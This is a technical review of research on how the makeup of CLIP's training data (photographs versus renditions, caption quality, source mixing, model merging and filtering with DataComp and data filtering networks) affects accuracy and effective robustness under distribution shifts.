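An ensemble has to run all its models on every image. Model merging averages their parameters, which gives a single network. Suppose that models start from the same parameters Θ₀ and that training on source i changes them by Δ_i. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), on data for language models, approximates training on a mixture with shares α_i by

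$$\Theta_{\text{mix}} \approx \Theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\Delta_i$$

The approximation is exact after one step of plain gradient descent, because the gradient of the mixture's loss is the weighted sum of the sources' gradients. In later steps, each model's gradient is computed at different weights, so the approximation gets worse as the models' weights diverge.

When models stay near a shared starting point, merging them can replace many training runs. *Merge to Mix* (2025) uses a merged model's score to estimate the score of a model fine-tuned on the corresponding datasets, which made it possible to check every subset of them. *MergeMix* (2026) similarly ranks mixtures for a late stage of language-model training and reports a rank correlation above 0.9 with the results of real training. With hundreds of datasets, it groups similar ones and searches within and between the groups.

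Other results give less reason to expect accurate predictions. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, raising an expert's weight usually improved performance in its own domain, but the losses elsewhere were "much less predictable", and predicting dilution depends on those losses. *Expert Merging* (2025) found that its best merged vision-language models scored higher on average than models trained on the mixture, by 0.79 points with one base model and 1.40 with another. Merging was therefore a good replacement for training on the mixture in this case, but an inexact predictor of its results. Training on the mixture still did better on some tests of reading text in images.

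*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that merging fails when models trained on single domains have drifted into incompatible regions of parameter space. Its remedy is to train each model on a mixture that favours that model's domain. CLIP models trained from scratch for 16 epochs on Flickr or Reddit alone have probably drifted much too far apart for parameter averaging to work, but averaging their scores does not require compatible parameters.

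### Keeping the models separate

Someone able to run several models could also use the ensemble itself instead of training on the mixture. *MoDE* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with clusters of pairs instead of websites. It sorts the captions of up to 2.5 billion pairs into 1,024 narrow topics, combines these into a few broad clusters and trains one CLIP "data expert" on each. All experts start from a model already trained for 27 of 32 epochs on the full data, so they are less specialised than single-source models. At test time, the experts whose topics are closest to the class names get more weight.

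Training experts on clusters of the data worked better than training them on random parts of it. With the smallest image encoder and the larger dataset, two experts trained on clusters reached a mean accuracy of 61.2% on 26 classification tests, compared with 60.0% for two trained on random parts. Averaging two models that had both trained on all the data also gave 60.0%, and a single model trained on everything scored 59.8%. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) puts cluster-trained experts inside one network and finds that the combined model's lead over its individual experts becomes clearer with more experts.

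Ma and colleagues also report higher accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, which they describe as a gain in robustness. They do not compute effective robustness, but it can be estimated from their results. The prediction in the table comes from a line drawn on probit axes through the results for their medium and large plain models, both trained on the same 2.5 billion pairs.

| Test set | Medium plain model | Large plain model | Line's prediction at 74.2% on ImageNet | Four medium experts |
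|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.1% | 79.2% | – | 74.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 65.0% | 72.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 84.2% | 92.1% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 68.9% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 49.5% | 72.3% | 56.2% | 55.7% |

The four experts are more accurate than the medium plain model on every test, but they lie almost exactly on the plain models' line. By the same calculation, the four small experts are within 0.6 points of the line, and the four large ones are 0.4 to 1.1 points above it. So nearly all of the improvement follows the trend, as one would expect from a better model trained on the same data. Two plain models are few for fitting a line, though four tests would be unlikely to agree this closely by chance.

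How the experts are weighted may explain the result. ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 class names as ImageNet, so each expert gets the same weight on sketches as on photographs, and an expert that was good at drawings would get no extra weight on them. Ma and colleagues also tried clustering by image features, which lets the weights depend on the test image. This reduced ImageNet accuracy from 65.5% for the plain model to 65.2%, but they do not report results on drawings.

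## What in a source makes CLIP robust to a given shift?

The simplest explanation for the source rankings is that a source helps on a shift because it already contains that kind of image. LAION would then do well on renditions such as drawings and paintings because web pages contain many of them, and YFCC would do badly because people mostly upload photographs to Flickr. If so, CLIP's results on ImageNet-R are not evidence that it can recognise a kind of picture it has never seen. Removing the renditions from a source and training CLIP on what is left would test this.

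### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), one person labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and very similar images. The labels were natural, rendition and ambiguous, and most cases were decided by texture. A picture that keeps the fine texture of real things counts as natural, even with a filter over it, while a sketch, painting or graphic with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. Collages, images made up mainly of text, and tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back are ambiguous. The labelling was done by hand, at up to 1,000 images an hour. When two other people relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority vote matched the original label 93% of the time.

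The researchers then used these labels to train two classifiers, one to find photographs and one to find renditions. They set both to be strict, so that about 98% of the images each one accepted in a validation set were correct. As a result, the first found only 41% of the photographs and the second only 35% of the renditions. Missing so many is acceptable when building clean training sets, since LAION has more than enough images.

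At these strict settings, the classifiers label 7.9% of LAION-200M as renditions, or about 16 million images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. At the default settings, the shares are 13.9% and 1.2%. The true share in LAION is probably even higher. Of the 19,000 images labelled by hand, 26% (4,978) were renditions. The strict settings also find only 35% to 41% of renditions, so a measured share of 7.9% implies a true share of roughly a fifth.

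The strict classifiers produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The other 64% of LAION-200M went into neither. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned the test sets in the same way, because these also mix photographs and renditions. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, they labelled 22 as photographs and 119 as ambiguous. The cleaned ImageNet-R keeps 15,847 of the original 30,000 images.

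### CLIP trained on photographs alone

The main comparison uses four training sets of about 57 million pairs each. The first is LAION-Natural, the second and third replace 13 million and 16 million of its photographs with renditions, and the fourth is a random sample of LAION-200M. The image encoder is a small vision transformer, trained for 32 epochs.

One of the tests, DomainNet, has 345 object classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. In the table, the accuracy on photographs is an average over ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's photographs. The accuracy on renditions is an average over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the other five DomainNet styles.

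| Training set | Photographs, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| With 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| With 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contains none. It loses no accuracy on photographs, so the model trained on LAION-Natural, which contains only photographs, is not weaker in general. The loss on renditions hardly depends on the amount of data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with between 4 million and 57 million image-text pairs, and on most rendition tests the photograph-only model reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained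 on an equally large random sample of LAION.

Effective robustness follows the same pattern. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained on any of these subsets of LAION have similar effective robustness. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch they differ greatly, and the models trained on LAION-Natural have the least. Their results there are close to those of models trained on ImageNet, although they were trained on about 50 times as many images.

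The two halves of LAION may differ in more than style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each half, and clip art captions may name the object more plainly than photo captions do. Better coverage of the test classes can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised accuracy on photographs too. The experiment doesn't rule out captions as an explanation.

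It is also unclear how much the ambiguous images contribute. The random sample contains many of them, and the classifiers count only about 8% to 14% of its images as renditions, yet it does nearly as well as the mixed set, which has 23%. Either the ambiguous images help, or the hand labels are right and the random sample has about as many renditions as the mixed set.

### Why removing near-matches did less damage

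An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP without the LAION images that most resembled the test images, and it kept most of its accuracy.

They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity of two images' vectors in an existing CLIP model. Accuracy rose with similarity. CLIP classified 35% of the test sketches correctly when the closest LAION image was rather different (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% when LAION held a near-copy. But removing the half of LAION-200M least similar to a test set left accuracy on that test set about the same.

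For the main experiment, they wanted a training set that was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image x that was closer:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

They also added ImageNet's own training images to LAION, each with a caption such as "a photo of a dog", so that the closest remaining match would be the same for both datasets.

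Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from CLIP's training data that closely matched the test images. For ImageNet-Sketch, they removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ImageNet accuracy as the CLIP model trained on the remaining images, would be expected to get only about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP's advantage over that model was therefore about 36 points before the removal and about 31 after. For ImageNet-R, they removed 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. They concluded that close matches explain little of CLIP's performance and that the scale and diversity of the data lead it to learn more general features.

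The two results are compatible because the 2023 study removed particular images, while the 2024 study removed a whole kind of image. If a test image were a sketch of a sitting terrier, the 2023 pruning would delete near-copies of it and probably other sketches of terriers, but it would leave most sketches of cats, chairs and teapots. The 2023 paper notes that sketches of other objects stayed in the training set and that it isn't obvious how to define the domain of all sketches.

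After pruning against six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 12 million, were renditions by a strict count with the later classifiers. The same count gives about 16 million in LAION-200M, so the pruning removed only a quarter of them. Removing that quarter, which most resembled the test images, lowered scores by 6 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 5 on ImageNet-R.

The 2023 study's explanation does not hold, at least for renditions, because scale and diversity gave CLIP little ability to recognise drawings once drawings were removed from its training data. A later experiment examined the separate question of how CLIP managed to recognise a sketched terrier from sketches of other things.

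### An optimal mixture of photographs and renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used their two clean training sets to mix kinds of image, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had mixed websites that each contained several kinds. They kept the total number of pairs fixed, varied the proportions and plotted accuracy on renditions against accuracy on photographs. They called the mixture whose point lay furthest from the origin the best overall. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to photographs as between 1:3 and 1:1 for every dataset size, but the caption of the corresponding plot gives 1:1 to 3:1, and nothing else in the paper shows which is right. Either way, the best training set contains a good deal of each.

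This is compatible with dilution, which concerns effective robustness on one shift at a time and also appears here. On renditions, a mixture's effective robustness lies between those of the photograph-only and rendition-only models. On photographs, the two kinds of data give nearly the same effective robustness, so there is little to dilute. The overall optimum depends on raw accuracy on both kinds of image, and each pure training set does badly on one of them.

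An optimum in the middle does tell us something about the shape of the trade-off. Let p be accuracy on photographs and r accuracy on renditions, so that the overall score is

$$\sqrt{p^2 + r^2}$$

A mixture can score higher than both pure recipes only if changing the proportions moves the model along a path that curves outwards, which means that it loses less on one kind of image than it gains on the other. If the path were a straight line between the two pure recipes' points, the highest score would always be at one of the ends, because the score is the distance from the origin, which is a convex function.

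The results for 57 million pairs show such a bulge. On the cleaned tests, replacing the first 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and cost 0.8 points on photographs. Replacing 3 million more brought only 1.3 points and cost 0.4. Most of the benefit had already come with the first 13 million. (At this size nobody could have tried a ratio of 1:1, because it would take 28 million renditions and LAION-Rendition has 16 million.)

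In another set of runs, Mayilvahanan and colleagues held the number of photographs fixed and added increasing numbers of renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs therefore help somewhat with renditions, but a small number of renditions helps more than a much larger number of photographs.

This suggests that adding YFCC to LAION does not necessarily make a model worse at recognizing drawings, even though it lowers effective robustness. However, the photographs in these runs all came from LAION, and YFCC's Flickr pictures and captions might have a different effect.

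### When other styles can stand in for the missing one

Removing all renditions at once can't show whether CLIP needs examples of the exact style it is tested on. Training on paintings and clip art might be enough for it to recognize sketches. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) built training sets to test this.

The training images came mostly from ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text, and from DomainNet's photographs. Different training sets added different combinations of DomainNet's other styles. DomainNet has no captions, so captions for its images were written from templates, half of which named the style ("a sketch of a lion") and half of which didn't ("an image of a lion"). Every test used the same 15 classes in the test style, such as sketches of lions, pizzas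 and tractors, and the model had to choose among all 345 classes.

Kempf and colleagues trained models under four main conditions. In the first, the model saw only photographs. The second added every style except the test style. The third instead added the test style to the photographs, but only for the 330 classes outside the test. The fourth included both additions. As an upper bound, they also trained models that had seen the 15 test classes in the test style. For each test style, they kept the training sets similar in size (the photograph-only set was slightly smaller), so more variety did not mean much more data.

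| Test style | Photographs only | Other styles, not the test style | Test style, other classes | Other styles and test style, other classes | Same, with the test classes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 19.5% | 30.1% | 19.2% | 28.1% | 44.3% |
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 17.1% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Painting | 34.1% | 33.8% | 31.4% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Infographic | 11.8% | 13.6% | 10.8% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
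| Doodle | 0.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 51.5% |

Other styles closed over 40% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the upper bound on sketches and clip art, without any examples of the test style. They made no difference on paintings, perhaps because a painting often has as much detail as a photograph and the photograph-only model already did fairly well. The model remained close to useless on doodles.

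Which styles were added mattered more than how many. When Kempf and colleagues added them one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles improved it little or slightly reduced it. Sketches were the most useful addition for clip art. The benefit of diversity seems to depend on whether the added styles share features with the test style, so a source can be varied without helping on a particular shift.

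Surprisingly, adding sketches of 330 other classes to the training photographs didn't change accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut, assigning any sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. To test this, they replaced those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes outside the 345 possible answers. Accuracy then rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the rest of the training data was only photographs, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when it also included the other styles.

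That last figure is not far below the upper bound of 44.3%, and it may explain the result of the 2023 pruning experiment. The pruned LAION still had sketches of many objects and plenty of related styles, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP combined what it had learned about sketches and about dogs. They consider this explanation likely but say it needs more checking, since LAION differs from their small, tidy training sets in many other ways.

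Such combining fails for doodles. A model that had seen doodles of the other 330 classes recognised about half of the doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% from the 15 classes it had not seen as doodles. Kempf and colleagues thought that captions naming the style might have made the model set doodles apart, so they retrained it without such captions. The image vectors for doodles moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the 15 classes fell to 0.7%. The image encoder still used different neurons for doodles than for other pictures of the same class. The researchers take this as a sign that CLIP can only transfer knowledge between styles if it processes them in similar ways from the middle layers on. The evidence is a correlation across a few styles, and doodles are also very different from everything else in the collection.

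The effect of diversity doesn't depend on captions. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels improved from 15.0% to 27.4% on sketches when their training data included the other styles, much as CLIP did.

Kempf and colleagues also repeated the sketch and clip-art experiments with Conceptual Captions in place of ImageNet-Captions. With CC-12M as the base, the "photographs only" model reached 48.3% on sketches, and adding the other styles raised this by only 3 points. Part of the reason for the smaller gain is that DomainNet's pictures make up a smaller share of the training data when the base is larger. The researchers also report that CC-12M contains many sketches and clip art, so the "photographs only" model was trained on those styles too.

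### What captions contribute

Drawings are of little use to CLIP if their captions don't describe what they show. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues isolated the effect of captions by using BLIP, an image-captioning model, to change them while keeping the images the same.

They trained CLIP on 100,000 pairs each from YFCC and CC-3M, once with the original captions and once with BLIP's captions for the same images. They then froze each image encoder, trained a linear classifier on top of it for each of 12 recognition tasks and averaged the accuracies.

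| Training on 100,000 images | CC-3M | YFCC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original captions | 53.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, BLIP captions | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| CLIP, five BLIP captions per image | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| SimCLR, no captions | 55.9% | 55.5% |

YFCC was 18 points behind Conceptual Captions with the original captions but slightly ahead with BLIP's. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from the text. YFCC's photographs, which come from Flickr, were about as useful as those in Conceptual Captions, as the results without captions confirm. Conceptual Captions gained little from new captions because its filters had already selected for descriptive ones.

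Variation in wording also affected CLIP's performance. Santurkar and colleagues wrote artificial captions for COCO images from a list of the objects in each. CLIP reached 59.2% when the captions named every object and always used the same word for it. This fell to 57.7% when the captions named only some of the objects, and to 56.6% when they also switched between synonyms. Using several captions per image made up for much of this loss, as the table shows for BLIP's captions.

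The effect shrinks quickly with more data. With 500,000 YFCC pairs, CLIP scored 58.8% on the original captions and 61.8% on BLIP's, a gap of 3 points instead of 20. Discarding the captions least like COCO's, without looking at the images, raised the score to 60.4% with the same number of pairs. Nguyen and colleagues used about 15 million YFCC pairs, so poor captions probably hurt their models less than in the smallest experiment.

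These results concern accuracy after further training, so they don't show whether better captions would move a source to a higher trend line. Fang and colleagues' comparison of captions with labels gives some reason to doubt that they would. But captions could matter more for zero-shot classification, because it uses the text encoder, which Santurkar and colleagues left out.

### Which of the six sources' results this explains

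The share of renditions in each source is a good explanation for the ranking on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Of the three sources that did well on ImageNet-R, LAION has millions of renditions by direct count, CC-12M has many according to Kempf and colleagues, and Shutterstock sells vector graphics and icons. YFCC and RedCaps consist mostly of photographs.

WIT fits this pattern less well, because it was in the weaker group on ImageNet-R even though Wikipedia has plenty of paintings, engravings and diagrams. Its artworks may mostly show people and places rather than objects like strawberries or brooms, or its captions may name the work and the artist but not the object shown. Sorting WIT's images with a classifier like the one used on LAION would at least show how many renditions it has.

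The shared trend on ImageNet-V2 agrees with the finding that removing the renditions from LAION made no difference to effective robustness on photographs.

RedCaps's lead on ObjectNet is still unexplained. Renditions can't be the reason, since ObjectNet has none. Close matches to the test images probably don't explain CLIP's robustness on ObjectNet in general. LAION is no more similar to ObjectNet than ImageNet is, and when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the 266,000 LAION images that were closer to ObjectNet's than ImageNet's were, accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 44.0% to 43.7%. Reddit users may photograph their belongings on kitchen tables and bedroom floors, much as ObjectNet's photographers did, which might explain the lead. Testing this would require sorting photographs by viewpoint and background, as the 2024 study sorted images by style, but those categories are harder to define.

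Captions may account for some of the differences in how fast accuracy rises with more pairs. YFCC's vague captions should slow learning, and Shutterstock's literal ones should speed it up. Captions are less likely to cause the differences between trend lines.

No study seems to have separated the effects of image content, captions and filtering across all six sources. It would be fairly simple to keep only the photographs from each source, caption them all with one model, and see whether the six lines on ImageNet-R move closer together. Isolating the effect of filtering would be harder, because a filter changes both the content and the captions, so one would need to go back to the unfiltered pages.

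## Can filtering or a chosen combination do better than plain mixing?

The six-source study drew its mixtures at random. A dataset builder can also filter individual image-text pairs, or combine sources because one supplies what another lacks. Both approaches have produced more accurate CLIP models than an unfiltered web crawl. It is less clear whether they put models on a higher trend line, because most of the gains on shifted tests are about as large as the gains on ImageNet would predict.

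### Theorem 3: filtering with a more robust model

Nguyen and colleagues extend their linear classifier to filtering. They start with a pool of training examples and a classifier θ_pre already trained on other data. The trend of θ_pre has a higher slope than the pool's, but no higher than 1. The filter is more likely to keep an example with image x and label y the more it agrees with θ_pre, measured as y⟨x, θ_pre⟩. They prove in Theorem 3 that the average classifier trained on the kept examples has a higher slope than the pool's, and at most that of θ_pre.

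The proof splits each labelled example yx into a part that points along θ_pre and a part at right angles to it. The noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, so the two parts are independent. The filter looks only at the first part and therefore leaves the average of the second unchanged. Along θ_pre it favours large values, which raises the average there. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{\text{filtered}}] = \theta_{\text{train}} + c\,\theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad c > 0$$

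This is a weighted sum of two directions, so by Theorem 2 its slope lies between theirs. In this model, filtering has the same effect as mixing in some data from the source that θ_pre learned from.

For a filter that keeps the fraction k of examples with the best agreement, one can work out how far the average moves along θ_pre. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each direction, φ the normal density and Φ⁻¹ the probit, then

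$$\text{shift} = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-k)\big)}{k}$$

Keeping the best 30% moves the average by 1.16σ, and keeping the best 10% moves it by 1.75σ. If the pool's slope is 0.6, that of θ_pre is 0.8, and σ is 1, keeping 30% raises the slope to 0.71 and keeping 10% raises it to 0.73. This assumes that both vectors have length 1 and the same inner product with the reference direction. The stricter filter raises the slope by only 0.02 more and leaves a third as many examples, so the trained classifier has more random error. Theorem 3 does not account for that error because it covers only the average classifier.

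LAION's filter motivated the theorem but works differently, using the similarity of image and caption instead of labels. Nguyen and colleagues say that their theorem does not fully justify this procedure. They also point out an untested premise, that OpenAI's CLIP has a higher slope than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl pages. If it doesn't, the theorem gives no reason to expect the filter to increase robustness.

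### Filtering moves models along the trend

A year later, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark, *DataComp*, that made it possible to check this. They collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, removed near-copies of the test images, and fixed the training code and the amount of training so that entrants could change only the data. At the "medium" scale, the pool has 128 million pairs and every model trains on 128 million pairs, with repeats if the chosen set is smaller. The robustness score is the average accuracy on the four shifts used in the six-source study plus ImageNet-A and the related 200-class test ImageNet-O.

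Gadre and colleagues trained models on both filtered and random subsets of the pool, and the random subsets give the trend for unfiltered data. The predictions below come from a line drawn on probit axes through two of these models, one trained on the whole pool and one on a random tenth of it. The models trained on a quarter, a half and three quarters of the pool fall within about 0.3 points of this line.

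| Filter, medium scale | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Six shifts | Unfiltered line's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128M | 17.6% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 0 |
| LAION's rule (English, similarity above 0.28) | 13M | 23.0% | 19.8% | 19.7% | +0.1 |
| Highest 30% by CLIP similarity | 38M | 27.3% | 23.0% | 23.2% | −0.2 |
| Caption mentions an ImageNet category | 31M | 25.5% | 21.5% | 21.7% | −0.2 |
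| Image resembles ImageNet's images | 29M | 26.8% | 21.3% | 22.8% | −1.5 |
| Resembles ImageNet and high CLIP similarity | 14M | 29.7% | 23.9% | 25.2% | −1.3 |

Filtering by CLIP similarity raised ImageNet accuracy by nearly ten points but left effective robustness almost unchanged. Gadre and colleagues likewise report that models trained with different filters follow one reliable trend, which lies above the trend for models trained on ImageNet.

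The untested premise may be the reason. At the largest scale, a model trained on OpenAI's private data scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 64.9% on the shifts. A model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 72.3% and 61.2%. If the unfiltered line has the same slope here as at the medium scale, it predicts 64.6% on the shifts for a model that scores 75.5% on ImageNet. In that case, the two sources are about equally robust on average, and Theorem 3 would predict little change from filtering one with a model trained on the other. The difference could be larger on a single shift, such as sketches.

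This also suggests that LAION's strong results on renditions come more from the web pages than from the filter. LAION and CC-12M are similarly robust despite their different filters, which supports the same conclusion.

The filters that select images like ImageNet's fall below the line. Gadre and colleagues grouped the pool's images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors and kept the clusters nearest to ImageNet's training images. Since ImageNet is nearly all photographs, this method probably discards many drawings. The same pattern appears with ten times as much data, where this filter gives slightly lower ImageNet accuracy than CLIP similarity (57.2% against 57.8%) and a shift average two points lower. Still, the best recipe combined this filter with CLIP similarity. At the largest scale, that combination produced DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on it reached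 67.9% on the shifts and 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points higher on ImageNet than a model trained for the same amount on OpenAI's data.

A filter can also be too strict. For CLIP similarity, keeping about 30% of the pool worked best. At the smallest scale, with the larger of two OpenAI models as the filter, ImageNet accuracy was 2.1% with the top 10% of the pool, 5.1% with the top 30% and 3.1% with the top 90%. CLIP similarity is a poor guide for choosing between websites. Shutterstock's pairs had the highest average similarity of four outside sources, but a model trained on 5 million of them had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the four.

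### Mixed sources can be diluted and more accurate

The second part of the benchmark allows entrants to use their own data. Gadre and colleagues trained models on five of the sources from the six-source study (all but Wikipedia), separately and combined. Their medium-scale results can be compared with the same unfiltered baseline.

| Training data, medium scale | ImageNet | Six shifts | Unfiltered line's prediction | Difference |
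|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 22.9% | 19.1% | 19.6% | −0.5 |
| LAION | 27.0% | 21.5% | 23.0% | −1.5 |
| CC-12M | 24.5% | 18.9% | 20.9% | −2.0 |
| RedCaps | 23.7% | 16.6% | 20.2% | −3.6 |
| YFCC | 23.2% | 13.7% | 19.8% | −6.1 |
| CC-12M, LAION, Shutterstock | 34.2% | 27.8% | 29.0% | −1.2 |
| CC-12M, LAION, RedCaps | 37.6% | 28.7% | 31.9% | −3.2 |
| CC-12M, RedCaps, Shutterstock, YFCC | 36.0% | 26.8% | 30.5% | −3.7 |
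| All five | 37.1% | 28.5% | 31.5% | −3.0 |

Every mixture has less effective robustness than its best source and more than its worst, whether measured on the probit scale or in points. These runs used a different image encoder and training recipe from Nguyen and colleagues', so they are good additional evidence for dilution. But dilution can matter little to someone who wants the highest score, since all four mixtures beat every single source on the shifted tests, and the mixture of all five sources beat the best single source by 7 points.

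Mixing probably helps because it reduces repetition. A model that sees 128 million pairs goes through LAION's 15 million more than eight times, but with all five sources it sees each pair only about twice. At the smallest scale, where models see only 12.8 million pairs, there is hardly any repetition to avoid, and mixing brought no gain. CC-12M alone scored 9.9% on ImageNet and 8.0% on the shifts, against 9.3% and 7.6% for all five sources.

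The individual differences are approximate, because each row is a single model and the average over six shifts can hide opposite changes. The LAION sample and the pool filtered by LAION's rule differ by 1.6 points in the last column of their tables, even though their pairs were chosen in nearly the same way. YFCC's deficit of 6.1 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

Shutterstock's own contents are a clearer example of a helpful combination. With ten times as much training, its photographs alone gave 48.5% on ImageNet and an average of 30.4% on the shifts, while its vector graphics alone gave 12.6% and 22.3%. The whole collection, which also includes other illustrations, gave 50.0% and 41.2%. Adding the graphics and other illustrations to the photographs therefore raised the shift average by almost 11 points without lowering ImageNet accuracy.

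Adding outside sources can also improve an already filtered pool. At this larger scale, training on the pool filtered by CLIP similarity gave 57.8% on ImageNet and 47.4% on the shifts. Adding the five sources raised these to 60.2% and 49.8%, and counting each added pair eight times raised them to 62.4% and 52.0%.

Another set of runs added four sources made up largely of photographs: CC-12M, RedCaps, YFCC and only the photographs from Shutterstock. When Gadre and colleagues counted these sources six times instead of once, ImageNet accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.5%, but the shift average rose only from 50.8% to 51.5%, so the extra weight helped mostly with photographs.

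At the largest scale, the four sources amounted to less than 1% of the original pool. Adding them raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to at most 77.6%, but lowered the score on retrieval (mostly matching images with the right captions) from 0.588 to 0.552. A model trained on DataComp-1B, which used a better filter and no outside data, reached 79.2% on ImageNet. So which addition is worth making depends on the filter already in use and on what the model is for.

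### Good data may be more useful in the filter

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) studied what makes a CLIP model good at choosing image-text pairs to train other CLIP models. They found that high accuracy wasn't necessary, since a model that scored 30 points lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP could be just as good a filter.

The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues took 10 million pairs from CC-12M and replaced growing shares of them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. The ImageNet accuracy of models trained on these mixtures fell steadily. But even a small share of unfiltered pairs made the models much less useful as filters, and the datasets filtered with them were only slightly better than unfiltered data. Mixing sources therefore seems to harm a filter much more than an image classifier.

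CLIP also worked better than simpler filters. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish CC-12M's images from Common Crawl's, and training on the datasets filtered this way gave at most 21.8% accuracy on ImageNet at DataComp's medium scale. Filtering with a CLIP model trained on the same CC-12M pairs raised this to 28.9%. A CLIP filter checks whether an image and its caption match, so it can accept a good pair even if its training data had few like it, while an image classifier can only select images that resemble those in CC-12M.

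A good filter doesn't require private data. Fang and colleagues trained one on CC-12M, its predecessor CC-3M and 15 million Shutterstock pairs. At medium scale, the dataset it selected gave 30.7% on ImageNet and 25.3% on the shifts, compared with 28.5% and 24.0% for a filter made from OpenAI's CLIP. At the next scale it kept a small lead on ImageNet, 59.1% against 57.8%. The medium-scale result on the shifts is 0.8 points below what the unfiltered line predicts, so the public filter also raised accuracy without adding effective robustness.

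Their best filter was trained on 357 million private image-text pairs with human-checked captions, then on ImageNet and two captioning datasets. Applying it to DataComp's largest pool produced DFN-2B. A model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet and 68.8% on the distribution shifts. Adding the filter's 357 million private training pairs to DFN-2B changed these scores by no more than 0.3 points.

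Fang and colleagues similarly compared two uses of ImageNet's training images. Mixing them into the training set raised accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but not on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Using them to fine-tune the filter raised accuracy on all five tests. The filter picks image-text pairs from the web that suit ImageNet's classes but are more varied than ImageNet's own images.

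However, higher accuracy on every shift doesn't mean higher effective robustness. At DataComp's second-largest scale, fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet and the captioning datasets raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points (62.4% to 67.8%) and the shift average by 3.2 (50.8% to 54.0%). The shift average therefore rose 0.6 points for each point gained on ImageNet, compared with 0.8 when going from the unfiltered pool to one filtered by CLIP similarity. Some effective robustness was probably lost, although Fang and colleagues' statement that fine-tuned filters maintain robustness is true of accuracy on the shifted tests.

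MetaCLIP, also from 2023, chooses pairs without a neural network. It matches captions against a list of keywords and limits how many pairs a common keyword can contribute. If the limit were 20,000 pairs, a keyword found in a million captions would keep about 2% of them, and one found in 5,000 would keep them all. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, a large MetaCLIP model scored 80.5% on ImageNet and 70.0% on the shifts.

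Gadre and colleagues had much less success with balancing. When they used an object detector to even out the classes in the pool, ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.6% to 3.8%. They suspect that their method repeated rare examples so often that the model had to distinguish pairs from copies of themselves. Limiting the number of examples of common subjects avoids this repetition. But keywords describe what a picture shows and give little indication of whether it is a photograph or a drawing, so balancing them may do little to improve robustness to shifts in style.

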